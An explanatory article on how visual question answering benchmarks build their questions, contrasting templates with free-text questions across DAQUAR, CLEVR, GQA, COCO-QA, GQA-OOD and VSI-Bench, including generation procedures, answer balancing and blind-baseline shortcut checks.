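# Template-generated and free-text questions in visual question answering benchmarks

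## What a visual question answering benchmark is, and two ways to write its questions

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering ordinary-language questions about an image or a video, such as "What color is the cat?" or "How many cats are in the image?" Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, point out that such questions cover many older computer vision problems, including recognising and counting objects.

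A visual question answering (VQA) benchmark is a fixed collection of pictures, questions and reference answers, with a rule for scoring replies. It is appealing partly because a program can do the scoring. For example, if a question asks what colour a cat is, the answer is a single word that a program can compare with the reference. Captions are harder to score this way because a photograph of a street has many acceptable ones, and according to Kafle and Kanan, the usual automatic caption scores often rank machine-written captions above human ones.

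One way to write the questions is with a template, a fixed sentence pattern with slots that a program fills in. Li and Yu (2026), in *From Hallucination to Grounding*, test spatial understanding with the template "Which object is taller: {A} or {B}?", whose two slots take the names of objects in the scene. The other way is to have people write free-text questions, which follow no set pattern. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, gathered about 760,000 of these from crowd workers, including "What is the mustache made of?", which someone writing templates in advance would probably not think of. The choice affects how well a model can score by guessing, whether a good score carries over to the questions people really ask, and how much the questions cost to produce.

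### DAQUAR had both kinds of question

The first major VQA dataset, DAQUAR, used both methods. *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes* (Malinowski and Fritz, 2014) introduced it, using 1,449 indoor photographs from an existing collection, NYU-Depth V2. Each photograph came with depth measurements and a segmentation, a map that labels every pixel with one of 894 object classes.

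For the templated part, the two researchers wrote eight patterns:

| Covers | Kind | Example | Template behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Counting | How many cabinets are in image1? | How many {object} are in {image_id}? |
| One image | Counting and colours | How many gray cabinets are in image1? | How many {color} {object} are in {image_id}? |
| One image | Room type | Which type of the room is depicted in image1? | Which type of the room is depicted in {image_id}? |
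| One image | Superlatives | What is the largest object in image1? | What is the largest {object} in {image_id}? |
| A set of images | Counting and colours | How many black bags? | How many {color} {object}? |
| A set of images | Negation, type 1 | Which images do not have sofa? | Which images do not have {object}? |
| A set of images | Negation, type 2 | Which images are not bedroom? | Which images are not {room_type}? |
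| A set of images | Negation, type 3 | Which images have desk but do not have a lamp? | Which images have {object} but do not have a {object}? |

A program filled the template slots with facts from the annotations, which produced unnatural wording such as "Which images do not have sofa?" The answer to each negation question is a list of images, so the task is closer to image search than to what most people now mean by VQA.

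The human part is far larger. Malinowski and Fritz asked five in-house participants for questions and answers and got 12,468 pairs, about nine per image, which they split into 6,794 for training and 5,674 for testing. They left the participants' mistakes in. They put no limits on the questions but restricted the answers to basic colours, numbers, the 894 object classes, or sets of those. The questions are therefore free-text, but the restriction on answers also narrows what people ask, since there is little point in asking why someone left the lamp on when the answer must be a colour, a number or an object. A typical pair is "What is behind the computer in the corner of the table?", with the answer "papers". A companion paper, *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge* (Malinowski and Fritz, 2014), reports that the human questions average 10.5 words and that the longest has 30. None of the templated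 examples in the table is longer than ten words.

Some later surveys confuse DAQUAR's templated and human parts. According to *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022), nine templates generated all the question-answer pairs automatically; according to *Visual Question Answering using Deep Learning* (2019), human annotators worked within nine templates. The original paper supports neither account. It has eight templates, and all 12,468 pairs belong to the human part. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, count only 420 questions in the templated part.

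Malinowski and Fritz also built a system to answer both kinds. A parser first turns the question into a logical form, in effect a small database query. The query then runs against a list of facts about the scene, which gives each object's class, colour and position in three dimensions. The probability of an answer A to a question Q, given a scene description W, is

P(A | Q, W) = Σ_T P(A | T, W) · P(T | Q)

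where the sum runs over the possible logical forms T. The factor P(A | T, W) is 1 if running T on W gives A, and 0 otherwise. For a given W, then, all the uncertainty lies in P(T | Q), that is, in working out what the question means.

Human segmentations make W close to correct. With these and 37 object classes, the system answered 59.5% of the templated questions correctly and 12.47% of the human-written ones. The 59.5% figure leaves out the third kind of negation, which needed too much computation; with it, the score was 56.0%. When the researchers replaced the human segmentations with the output of a computer vision program, accuracy fell to 11.25% on templated questions and 9.69% on human-written ones, so the gap between the two kinds of question nearly disappeared.

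The system scored 59.5% on templated questions after training on 140 templated pairs, and 12.47% on human questions after training on human pairs. Because it was never trained on templates and then tested on free text, the experiment did not measure transfer from one to the other. The scores suggest that the human questions were harder, but wording was only part of the difference. The human questions were longer, named more objects and nested one spatial reference inside another, so a person's rewording of "How many cabinets are in image1?" might have been nearly as easy as the template.

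The scale is different too. When independent annotators answered the human questions for the 37-class version, their answers matched the reference 60.27% of the time, so 100% was not a realistic target for the system. Malinowski and Fritz report no such figure for the templated part. Still, each test set had nearly 300 questions, and a 47-point difference is far larger than chance would produce at that size, so the human questions were harder for this system.

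### Answering without the picture

A model can answer a visual question correctly without using the image. It may rely on a shortcut, which is a pattern that yields the right answer without the ability the question is meant to test. The free-text dataset of 2015 has 73 questions reading "What color are the trees?", and Kafle and Kanan found that the majority answer is "green" for 70 of them. A model could get those 70 right by always answering "green". In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish shortcuts that rest on general knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, from those that rest on regularities in a benchmark's own questions and answers. The shortcut in the tree questions probably rests on both.

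The standard check is a blind baseline, the score of a model that gets the question and any answer options but no image. The vision-blind gap is the same model's score with the image minus this baseline. *Ask Your Neurons* (Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz, 2015) reports an early example on DAQUAR's human questions. Its neural network scored 19.43% with the images, and a version given no images in training or testing scored 17.15%, a gap of about 2.3 points. On the reduced set of 25 test images, a variant able to give answers of several words scored higher without images (32.32%) than with them (29.27%), though the difference is only about nine questions out of 297.

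A gap this small can mean that the questions are easy to guess or that the model makes poor use of the picture, and the score alone does not show which. Malinowski and colleagues also asked people to answer without the images. They got between 7% and 8% right, compared with 50.2% for people who saw the images. Much of DAQUAR therefore does require looking, and the 2015 network was bad at it. The version of the network that received no images also beat the people who had none by more than nine points, probably because it had trained on thousands of DAQUAR's answers and learned which ones are common. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 4.4%.

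### Wording, answer and picture are separate choices

The designers of a benchmark separately choose how to word the questions, what form the answers take (for example a short phrase, a number or one option from a list), and whether the pictures are real or rendered. People often talk as if these choices came together, with "templated" meaning machine-made questions about cartoonish scenes and "free-text" meaning human questions with open answers about photographs.

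The word "synthetic" can describe either the questions or the images in a benchmark. Malinowski and Fritz use it for their templated question-answer pairs, which are about real photographs. Kafle and Kanan use it for the 50,000 clipart scenes in the 2015 dataset, though people wrote all the questions about those scenes.

Question wording, image type and answer format can be combined in almost any way. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, had crowd workers write free-text questions about computer-rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders. The resulting dataset, CLEVR-Humans, accepts only answers that also occur in CLEVR, the templated benchmark that supplied the scenes. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, used patterns to generate questions about 113,000 photographs. Agrawal and colleagues let a model respond to the same question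 with an open-ended answer or by picking from 18 candidates.

CLEVR differs from the free-text dataset of 2015 in both its question wording and its pictures, so either could explain a difference in how easy the answers are to guess. Hudson and Manning trace much of the bias in early VQA data to the world itself, where most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden. Photographs contain that bias however the questions are written, so a templated question about the colour of a tomato would be just as easy to guess unless the dataset's makers deliberately chose some photographs of green tomatoes.

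### From 2015 to 2026

Free-text questions became the main approach soon after DAQUAR. Agrawal and colleagues wanted questions that required a greater variety of knowledge and reasoning than templates or closed answer lists allowed. They achieved this with a much larger dataset than DAQUAR, but it also had guessable answers. In response, Johnson and colleagues built CLEVR in 2016, using rendered scenes and questions generated from templates so that they could control the biases and know which reasoning steps each question required. GQA applied the same approach to photographs in 2019.

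Video benchmarks followed a similar course some years later. Question answering about video is at least as old as the 2015 dataset, whose paper cites a video project with two collections of 15 clips each. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a benchmark with more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces. Most of the questions came from templates, and people wrote only the ones about route planning.

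Templates suit spatial questions because the answers are geometric. If the makers have an object's coordinates, a program can calculate how far it is from the door, while a human annotator watching the video could only estimate the distance. Several spatial benchmarks from 2026 use templates. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) uses a program to fill its templates with distances and directions computed from a robot simulator, and gives each question four options. *ReVSI* (2026) rebuilds VSI-Bench with corrected annotations, more varied templates and a human check on every question.

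This checking matters because computed answers can be wrong if the coordinates behind them are wrong. Ten annotators reviewed the questions in *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), another templated set, which led to 157 corrected answers, 143 rewritten questions or options, and 36 deletions.

Not everyone has gone back to templates. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2026) surveys datasets for training models in spatial reasoning and lists four main ways of constructing them: rules and templates, prompting a language model, procedural generation, and methods that keep a human in the loop. For *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in streaming video, annotators wrote all the questions and answer options from scratch, following a rule that no question should be answerable from world knowledge,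 habits of language or elimination of options.

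## How a template engine writes and answers its questions

A template engine works from a scene graph rather than the image itself. A scene graph is a structured record of an image's objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For a kitchen photograph, it might have an entry for a refrigerator with the attribute "white" and a link labelled "to the left of" from the refrigerator to a table. The engine uses this record both to fill its templates and to compute the answers, so nobody has to look at the photograph and answer the questions.

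Most reasons for using templates follow from this. Once the labels exist, a program can generate questions in bulk, and Johnson and colleagues generated 999,968 for CLEVR. The designer decides in advance what answers a template can have. In CLEVR, every answer is "yes", "no", a number from 0 to 10 or a single attribute value such as "cyan", so a program can score it by exact match. The designer also knows which steps lead to each answer. Johnson and colleagues complained that earlier benchmarks mixed up failures of recognition, reasoning and common sense, so a wrong answer revealed little about what had gone wrong.

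Templates also help designers make answers harder to guess. An engine can produce far more questions than a benchmark needs, so the designer can discard questions selectively until no answer is much more likely than the others.

### Questions as small programs

To compute an answer, the engine needs the question in a form that a computer can run. CLEVR and GQA both use a functional program, a question written as a chain of operations on the scene graph. In CLEVR, "How many red things are there?" becomes

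`count(filter_color(red, scene()))`

which runs from the inside out. `scene` returns every object in the picture, `filter_color` keeps the red ones, and `count` returns how many are left. CLEVR's whole repertoire is short:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| scene | Nothing | All objects in the picture |
| filter | A set of objects and a size, colour, material or shape | The objects that match |
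| unique | A set of objects | Its only member, or an error if it has none or several |
| relate | One object and a direction | Every object in that direction from it |
| same | One object and a kind of attribute | Every other object that shares the attribute |
| AND, OR | Two sets of objects | Their overlap, or the two combined |
| count | A set of objects | A number |
| exist | A set of objects | Yes or no |
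| query | One object and a kind of attribute | The value, such as "red" |
| equal, less than, greater than | Two numbers (or, for equal, two attribute values) | Yes or no |

Each function's inputs and outputs have fixed types, which determine how the functions combine. `count` takes a set of objects, so it can follow `filter` or `relate` but not `query`, which returns a word. Some programs are a single chain, while others are trees with two branches that meet at an AND or a comparison.

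Johnson and colleagues classify each question by its outermost function. This lets them report a model's accuracy on counting separately from its accuracy on comparing two objects. They can also compare its accuracy on chain-structured questions with its accuracy on tree-structured questions that contain the same number of spatial relations. To do this with free-text questions, someone would first have to read each one and decide what it requires.

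### Generating CLEVR

CLEVR creates each scene graph before its image. A program picks between three and ten objects at random. Each is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. Blender, a 3D graphics program, then renders the scene, with the lights and camera shifted slightly each time. Objects may not intersect, and each must be at least partly visible. Small margins must also separate their centres in the image, because "left of" becomes ambiguous when one object is almost directly in front of another.

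People use spatial words such as "behind" in ways that depend on viewpoint and context. Johnson and colleagues found it hard to generate questions that matched this usage, so they settled for a geometric definition in CLEVR. They project the camera's viewing direction onto the ground, and one object is behind another if it lies further along that direction. A cube at the far left is therefore behind a sphere at the far right whenever it is further along, even though a person might hesitate to describe it that way.

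The questions come from 90 families, each with one program template and an average of four text templates that word it differently. The researchers wrote one or two wordings for each family, and crowd workers supplied the rest. *CLEVR Question Generation*, the documentation for the generator, gives in full a template for questions about the size of an object that stands in some direction from another object. Its nine slots are the size, colour, material and shape of each object, plus the direction. All except the direction can stay empty. The template has six wordings, including "What size is the ... left of the ...?" and "There is a ... left of the ...; how big is it?", and the generator picks one at random. It also swaps in synonyms such as "ball" for "sphere", and drops optional words like "that is" half the time.

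The template also has a constraint that the size slot of the object being asked about must stay empty. Otherwise, the program could generate "What size is the big thing left of the sphere?" Another type of constraint requires two parts of a question to refer to different sets of objects, which rules out "Are there an equal number of spheres and balls?"

An invented scene with five objects shows how the template works. The position columns give each object's distance from the left edge and from the camera.

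| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape | From left | From camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | Grey | Metal | Cube | 1 | 3 |
| B | Small | Red | Rubber | Sphere | 3 | 1 |
| C | Small | Blue | Rubber | Cube | 5 | 4 |
| D | Large | Red | Metal | Cylinder | 6 | 2 |
| E | Large | Green | Metal | Sphere | 8 | 5 |

If each attribute can also be left unspecified, one object has 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 324 possible descriptions. The object whose size must stay blank has 108. With four possible directions, the template can be filled in 324 × 4 × 108 = 139,968 ways, most of which make no sense for this scene. CLEVR's largest templates have 19 slots. A chain of four descriptions joined by three directions has that many, and it can be filled in about 700 billion ways before any constraints apply.

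The generator therefore uses a depth-first search. It fills the slots in the order in which the program will use them, checks each partial question against the scene graph, and backs up as soon as one fails. Suppose it first tries "sphere" as the description of the reference object. Two spheres fit, so it drops that description together with all 432 fillings that begin with it. "Red sphere" fits only B, so the search goes on to the direction and the second object. "Behind" with "cube" fails, since both cubes are further from the camera than B. "Right" with "cube" leaves only C, and the result is the question "What size is the cube right of the red sphere?", with the program

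`query_size(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(right, unique(filter_shape(sphere, filter_color(red, scene())))))))`

which runs as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| scene | A, B, C, D, E |
| filter_color: red | B, D |
| filter_shape: sphere | B |
| unique | B |
| relate: right | C, D, E |
| filter_shape: cube | C |
| unique | C |
| query_size | Small |

After random wording and synonyms, the published question might read "How big is the block to the right of the red ball?"

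Johnson and colleagues wanted to exclude two kinds of question, ill-posed and degenerate. An ill-posed question has no single answer. "What size is the sphere right of the grey cube?" is ill-posed here because both B and E are to the right of A, so `unique` returns an error. A degenerate question includes wording that isn't needed to answer it. "What size is the cylinder right of the red sphere?" is degenerate because the scene has only one cylinder, so a model could ignore the sphere. Questions with neither fault can still have an easier route to the answer on a particular image, and effective question size measures this.

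The search can allow some degenerate questions. CLEVR's first author, Justin Johnson, posted a version of the generating script on GitHub. It lists possible combinations of direction and description for a second object, and allows the direction to be unnecessary in up to about a tenth of them.

The last stage is rejection sampling, which discards good questions whose answers are already too common. The posted script keeps a tally of answers for each template. It rejects a question if its answer's tally is more than 1.1 times the second-highest tally, or more than five times the median. If the size template has so far produced "small" 25 times and "large" 20 times, the limit is 22, so the script discards the question about the blue cube. By default, the tallies reset every 250 scenes. For questions about whether something exists, the script also makes up as many descriptions that match nothing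 in the scene as there are descriptions that match something, so that "no" comes up often enough.

When a question has only two possible answers, these rules make both answers nearly equally common. Johnson and colleagues found that a network given no images scored about 50% on size questions and 12.5% on colour questions, which is chance for two sizes and eight colours. Counting questions were harder to balance because a scene with at most ten objects seldom contains eight of anything, and some of CLEVR's answers remained easier to guess than others.

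### Moving the method to photographs

CLEVR's attributes allow only 96 different objects, and Hudson and Manning argue that such a small set lets a model memorise the combinations. For GQA they used photographs, which people have to label because they don't come with scene graphs. They took most of their labels from Visual Genome, where crowd workers had already described the objects, attributes and relations in each image, and gathered another 5,000 hidden scene graphs for the test set.

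Visual Genome's annotators had used their own words, so the labels contained typos, rare terms and several names for the same thing. Hudson and Manning corrected and merged them, leaving 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations. They removed relations that would have made odd questions, such as a woman "in" a shirt or a hand "hugging" a bear. They also added relations that a program could work out from the existing labels, including which objects are to the left of others and which share a colour.

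Missing labels are a more serious problem than misspelt ones. If an annotator skipped one of two apples, "What color is the apple?" may have two answers. If the annotator skipped the only apple, the engine will answer "no" to "Is there an apple in the picture?" and a model that correctly answers "yes" will be marked wrong. Hudson and Manning therefore ran object detectors over the photographs, counting even low-confidence detections, before treating an object as unique or absent. This should reduce the errors, but GQA's answers still depend on annotators and detectors, whereas CLEVR's labels are complete by construction.

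GQA's engine has 524 patterns. Hudson and Manning wrote 250 of them and derived the other 274 from human-written questions in the free-text dataset of 2015 by replacing words with slots. For example, "What color is the apple?", with the answer "red", became "What {type} is the {object}?", with the answer "{attribute}". Some patterns have optional parts, such as "do you think", that the engine includes at random.

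A single pattern can produce questions of varying length and complexity, because its slots accept nested references. The slot in "What color is the {object}?" can take "apple", "apple to the left of the white refrigerator", or a longer phrase that refers to a third object. Each added reference adds steps to the functional program. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program selects the tables, keeps the white one, follows the relation "on" to the apple and queries its colour.

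Many questions also need a decoy. In a multiple-choice question, this is a wrong option, like "green" in "Is the apple green or red?" when the apple is red. Hudson and Manning also use the word for the false detail in a yes/no question. Random decoys would make the questions too easy, as few models would need the picture to answer "Is the girl eating a bicycle?" GQA's engine picks decoys that plausibly go with the subject and the rest of the scene, so a question about a girl eating cake might mention ice cream. It uses lists the researchers made by hand to exclude decoys too close to the truth, such as orange for a pink object. It also avoids references that give away the answer, as in "What color is the red apple?", and relations that often have several correct answers, as in "What is on the table?"

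The published files contain the results of this work. In the sample entry on Stanford University's download page, the question is "Is there a red apple on the table?" The short answer is "no", and the longer answer is that there is an apple but it is green. The entry also lists the program's steps, the objects that the words refer to, the identifiers of other questions whose answers follow from this one, and the question's balancing groups.

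*FG-GraphBench* (2026), a test of fine-grained visual understanding, takes four types of question from GQA's relation patterns. Its question generator picks a type at random, with a 60% chance of a question that asks for an object in some relation to another, and then draws the objects from paths through a scene graph.

### Balancing 22 million questions

GQA's engine produced 22,669,678 questions, and some answers were far too common among them. Hudson and Manning reduced the set to 1.7 million.

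They used the functional programs to sort the questions into groups at two levels. A question's global group is the type of answer it calls for, such as a colour. Its local group also takes in the subject, such as the colour of an apple. They smoothed the answers in each global group first and then in each local group. Within a group, a program lists the answers from most to least frequent, with c₁, c₂ and so on as their shares of the group's questions. For each position i in the list, it discards questions from the first i answers until

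(c₁ + … + cᵢ) / (1 − (c₁ + … + cᵢ)) ≤ b

where b is a limit on how far the common answers may outnumber the rest. The program also keeps the ratio cᵢ₊₁/cᵢ, between each answer and the next most frequent one, within a minimum and a maximum.

Suppose a group has 100 questions about the colours of apples, with 70 answers of "red", 20 of "green" and 10 of "yellow", and b is 1.5. At the first position, the program compares the 70 reds with the 30 other answers. The ratio is 2.33, so it discards 25 reds, which leaves 45 and lowers the ratio to 1.5. At the second position, it compares the 65 remaining reds and greens with the 10 yellows. The limits on neighbouring answers keep green from becoming rarer than yellow at this step. Without them, cutting reds and greens in proportion until the ratio fell to 1.5 would leave about 10 reds and 5 greens.

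Red therefore remains the most common answer in the group. Hudson and Manning intended this because they wanted to make guessing less successful while keeping the tendencies of real photographs. They report that balancing raised the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread, by 72%. Afterwards they reduced the number of questions of some types and removed near-duplicates.

### GQA's scores and the consistency measure

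The published results compare several baselines with two of the better models of the time and with people:

| Method | Open questions | Binary questions | All questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in global group | 16.52% | 42.99% | 28.93% | 51.78% |
| Most common answer in local group | 16.99% | 47.53% | 31.31% | 54.34% |
| Image network without the question | 1.74% | 36.05% | 17.82% | 62.40% |
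| Question network without the image | 22.69% | 61.90% | 41.07% | 68.68% |
| The two networks combined | 31.80% | 63.26% | 46.55% | 74.57% |
| BottomUp, winner of a 2017 VQA challenge | 34.83% | 66.64% | 49.74% | 78.71% |
| MAC, a network designed for multi-step questions | 38.91% | 71.23% | 54.06% | 81.59% |
| People | 87.4% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 98.4% |

The blind baseline scored 41.07% (the abstract gives 42.1%), and adding the image to the same kind of network gained only about 5.5 points. Humans scored 89.3%, based on the majority vote of five crowd workers on each of 4,000 questions. Most of the questions therefore have answers that people can find, so much of the shortfall was due to the models of 2019. When Hudson and Manning gave MAC the functional programs instead of the worded questions, its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 59.7%. GQA's wordings were evidently varied enough to cause some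 of the mistakes, even though a program assembled them.

The last column of the table depends on the functional programs. If the answer to "What color is the apple?" is "red", then the answer to "Is the apple red?" has to be "yes" and the answer to "Is the apple green?" has to be "no". Since every question has a program, and the designers have specified which programs' answers settle which others, a computer can find all such entailed questions. The consistency measure checks whether a model gets them right:

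consistency = (1/|Q|) · Σ (entailed questions of q answered correctly) / (all entailed questions of q)

The sum runs over Q, the set of questions the model answered correctly. For example, if Q contains two questions, and the model correctly answers three of the four questions entailed by the first and one of the two entailed by the second, its consistency is (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 62.5%.

MAC's score of 81.59% means that it got nearly one in five entailed questions wrong after a correct answer, while people got fewer than one in 50 wrong. The paper's text says that the question-only network contradicted itself almost half the time, but the network's score of 68.68% implies a little under a third. That score also shows that a model can be fairly consistent without the image, probably because many entailed questions are yes/no questions and a guess is often right. Consistency is therefore most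 useful alongside accuracy. It also leaves out contradictions among a model's wrong answers, since Q contains only correct ones.

### Questions made from captions

Questions can also be generated without a scene graph. *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering* (Ren, Kiros and Zemel, 2015) introduced COCO-QA, a dataset of questions generated from captions that people had written for photographs. The photographs and captions came from COCO, a large image collection with about five captions per image.

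Ren and colleagues make a question by removing a word from a caption, and that word becomes the answer. "A man is riding a horse" becomes "What is the man riding?", with the answer "horse". A parser first works out the grammar of the caption. The program then splits compound sentences, changes "a" to "the", replaces the answer with a question word and moves that word to the front along with the verb. A number in the caption yields a "how many" question, and a phrase beginning with "in" can yield a "where" question. Colour questions are simpler and use a true template, "What is the color of the {object}?" The dataset has 117,684 questions, about 70% of them about objects. Ren and colleagues restricted every answer to a single word to avoid the problem of scoring longer replies.

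They preferred captions to labels partly because questions made from captions would keep some of the variety of human language. They also expected these questions to be easier than DAQUAR's, since a caption tends to mention the obvious things in a picture.

To limit frequent answers, the program considers question-answer pairs one at a time, after discarding those with very rare answers. It accepts a pair with answer a with probability

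p = 1 if count(a) ≤ K

p = exp(−(count(a) − K) / K₂) otherwise

where count(a) is the number of pairs already accepted with that answer, K is 100 and K₂ is 200. The first hundred or so questions with the answer "two" all get in. When there are 300, the next one has a probability of exp(−(300 − 100)/200) = exp(−1), or about 0.37. At 1,000 the probability is about 0.01.

The formula does not fit the published dataset, in which "two" is the answer 3,116 times. COCO-QA's 123,287 images have roughly 616,000 captions. Even if every caption had produced a question with the answer "two", the formula would have kept only about 1,700 questions on average. The program may have run on separate batches or with other constants.

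Ren and colleagues report that the procedure, whatever its exact form, cut the frequency of the most common answers in the test set from 24.98% to 7.30%. This protects against guessing less than the drop suggests, because the formula counts each answer across the whole dataset, and an answer can be rare overall but still obvious from a question's wording. CLEVR and GQA instead balance the answers to similar questions against one another. On COCO-QA, a model that received only the words of the question, without their order or the image, scored 37.52%, compared with 57.84% for the best system with images. For counting questions, the corresponding scores were 43.56% and 47.66%.

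The grammar rules also produced a lot of bad English. One question begins "What does an intersection show on one side and two double-decker buses" and has the answer "building". Another reads "What does the man rid while wearing a black wet suit?", and "How many red velvet cup cakes with no frosting on a flowered plate?" has no verb. Kafle and Kanan found some questions completely unintelligible. They blame the way the program breaks up long sentences, which fails when a caption contains clauses or unusual constructions. A badly written CLEVR template would be easy to find and correct because there are only a few hundred, but COCO-QA's sentences came from a great many captions, so its mistakes are harder to find.

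### What the labels and functions leave out

An engine can generate a question only if the labels contain the necessary facts and a function can compute the answer from them. CLEVR's scene graphs record every object's position, but no function measures distance, so the engine cannot generate a question about which object is nearest to the sphere. It can generate a question about whether there are more cubes than spheres, but not about how many more, because it has no subtraction function. In a rendered world where the labels are complete, a designer can fill these gaps fairly easily by writing the missing function and adding a new question family.

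According to Hudson and Manning, 10.3% of the questions in VQA 2.0, a later version of the 2015 free-text dataset, involve counting, and none of GQA's do. They suggest that an update might add counting questions. A counting function would be simple to write, but for photographs it would give the wrong number whenever an annotator had overlooked an object. Detectors that can confirm there is only one bear may also be less reliable at confirming that there are seven birds.

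GQA also has no questions that require reading text in the image, which make up 3% of VQA 2.0, and no "why" questions, which make up 1.2%. No function can answer "What does the sign read?" from a scene graph that records the sign but not its wording. Answering "Why is the person using an umbrella?" would require a graph that contains reasons as well as objects, attributes and relations. Hudson and Manning regard the narrower range as partly an advantage, because GQA's questions have definite answers that depend only on the image. VQA 2.0, by contrast, includes the question "Does this man need a haircut?", which a person wrote about a photograph that is also in GQA.

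Designers can widen the range of questions by giving the engine more facts. *ReasonVQA* (2025) combines images with Wikidata, a public database of general knowledge, and fills hand-written templates from its entries. The answer to one of its questions is the architect César Pelli, whose name would not appear in a list of visible objects. For multi-step questions, the program replaces the name in a simple template with a clause that is itself a small question, much as GQA nests its references. The answers can go well beyond what the picture shows, but only where Wikidata has an entry and somebody has written a template for it.

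## Shortcuts in templated questions

A template engine generates many questions in the same form and computes all the answers from one collection of scenes. If the scenes are uneven, or the program samples them unevenly, the answers to that template's questions will be skewed too. Suppose a program applies "How many {object}s are in this room?" to a thousand bedrooms. Bedrooms often have two pillows, two lamps and two bedside tables, so a model trained on these questions can learn to answer "two" without using the pictures. Human-written questions also have language priors, but a template repeats its wording exactly, which probably makes the shortcut quicker to learn.

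### What a text-only network learned from CLEVR

Johnson and colleagues tested CLEVR's balancing with two methods that never receive the image. One gives the most common training answer for each type of question. The other is an LSTM, a neural network that reads the question word by word and can therefore use its wording.

| Question type | Most common answer | LSTM without the image | Best network with the image | People |
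|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 50.2% | 61.1% | 71.1% | 96.6% |
| Counting | 34.6% | 41.7% | 52.2% | 86.7% |
| Whether two numbers are equal | 51% | 63% | 60% | 79% |
| Whether one number is smaller | 52% | 73% | 82% | 87% |
| Whether one number is larger | 50% | 71% | 74% | 91% |
| All questions | 41.8% | 46.8% | 68.5% | 92.6% |

If the wording of the questions held no clues to the answers, the LSTM would do no better than always giving the most common answer. Its accuracy was roughly at that level on questions about an object's colour or size, but it was 11 points higher on existence questions and 7 points higher on counting questions.

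Johnson and colleagues suspect that the length of the description is the clue to the answer. A longer description fits fewer objects. In a scene of six random objects, the chance that at least one is red is about 55%, while the chance that at least one is a small red metal cube is about 6%. The generator balances "yes" and "no" answers across each question family, which contains both short and long descriptions. A family can therefore be balanced overall even though the answer to most of its longest questions is "no".

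The same clue would help with comparisons. In "Are there more red things than small blue metal cubes?", the shorter description probably fits more objects, so "yes" is a good guess. Results from one of the other networks support this explanation. That network received the image, but it received the question as an average of its words, so it couldn't tell which words belonged to which description. It scored between 49% and 54% on the three kinds of comparison, close to chance.

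On counting questions, which were also harder to balance, adding the image to an LSTM raised its score only from 41.7% to 43.7%. Nearly all of that score was available from the text, so a reader who saw only the 43.7% might overestimate the network's ability to count.

### Rare and common answers in GQA

GQA's creators deliberately kept some of the tendencies of real photographs in its answers. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, measured how well models do when the right answer goes against those tendencies. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, sorts existing GQA questions by how common each answer is among similar questions.

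They start from GQA's local groups, such as all questions about the colour of a rose, and keep the groups with uneven answers. Their measure of evenness is

−(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log d

where pᵢ is the share of the group's questions with answer i, and d is the number of different answers. A perfectly even group scores 1, and they keep groups below 0.9. Within a group, an answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer. Suppose 100 questions about roses have 60 answers of "red", 25 of "white" and 15 of "yellow". The evenness is 0.85, so the group stays in. The average answer occurs 33 times, which puts the limit at 40 and makes white and yellow rare.

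The test set has 1,063 questions with rare answers and 1,733 with common ones. These are some of the results:

| Method | Rare answers | Common answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in global group, no image | 17.8% | 24.1% | 6.3 |
| LSTM, no image | 24.0% | 34.8% | 10.8 |
| BottomUp | 42.1% | 49.1% | 7.0 |
| BAN4 | 47.2% | 51.9% | 4.7 |
| LXMERT | 49.8% | 57.7% | 7.9 |

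Every network that used images did worse on questions with rare answers, including LXMERT, the most accurate one. When the right answer was rare, LXMERT gave a common answer about a quarter of the time. With a stricter definition of rare, that share rose to 42%.

The networks may still have used the picture. Kervadec and colleagues also trained a network on GQA's own object labels in place of the image, and its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. Networks may therefore fall back on common answers mostly when they can't recognise what the image shows, which seldom happens with accurate labels. For example, "red" is the best guess if a network can't identify the colour of a rose.

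The experiment also gives some support to balancing. Kervadec and colleagues trained BottomUp once on GQA's balanced questions and once on samples of the unbalanced ones. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 60.7% after balanced training and 59.8% after unbalanced, but accuracy on the rarest answers was 24.6% for the balanced version and 18.3% for the unbalanced one.

Changing the network was less successful. Three training methods meant to stop a model from relying on the question alone lowered BottomUp's score on rare answers from 42.1% to between 30.8% and 35.7%. One of them had raised the same network's score from 40.1% to 52.0% on VQA-CP2, which rearranges human-written questions so that the common answers differ between training and testing. A method that helps with one artificial shift in the answers may not help with rare answers in general.

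### How VSI-Bench generates its questions

CLEVR and GQA come with large training sets, so anyone can train a text-only model and see what it learns. Most recent benchmarks have only a test set, and their makers usually check for shortcuts by removing the images and prompting an existing model. VSI-Bench passed such a check.

Yang and colleagues took the benchmark's videos from three collections of scanned indoor spaces. Each labelled object in the scans has a bounding box, the smallest box that encloses it. A program converts this data into a common format, fills in the templates and calculates the answers. The following table covers five of the eight tasks and lists patterns that Brown and colleagues and *ReVSI* later reported in the answers.

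| Task | How the program gets the answer | Pattern in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Counts the labelled objects of one category | More than half are "2" |
| Object size | Takes the longest side of the bounding box | Many categories hardly vary: beds average 216 cm, with a standard deviation of 17 cm |
| Room size | Calculates the area from the scanned points | Sizes follow a regular curve (roughly log-normal) |
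| Distance between two objects | Finds the shortest distance between points in the two boxes | Most are under 2 metres |
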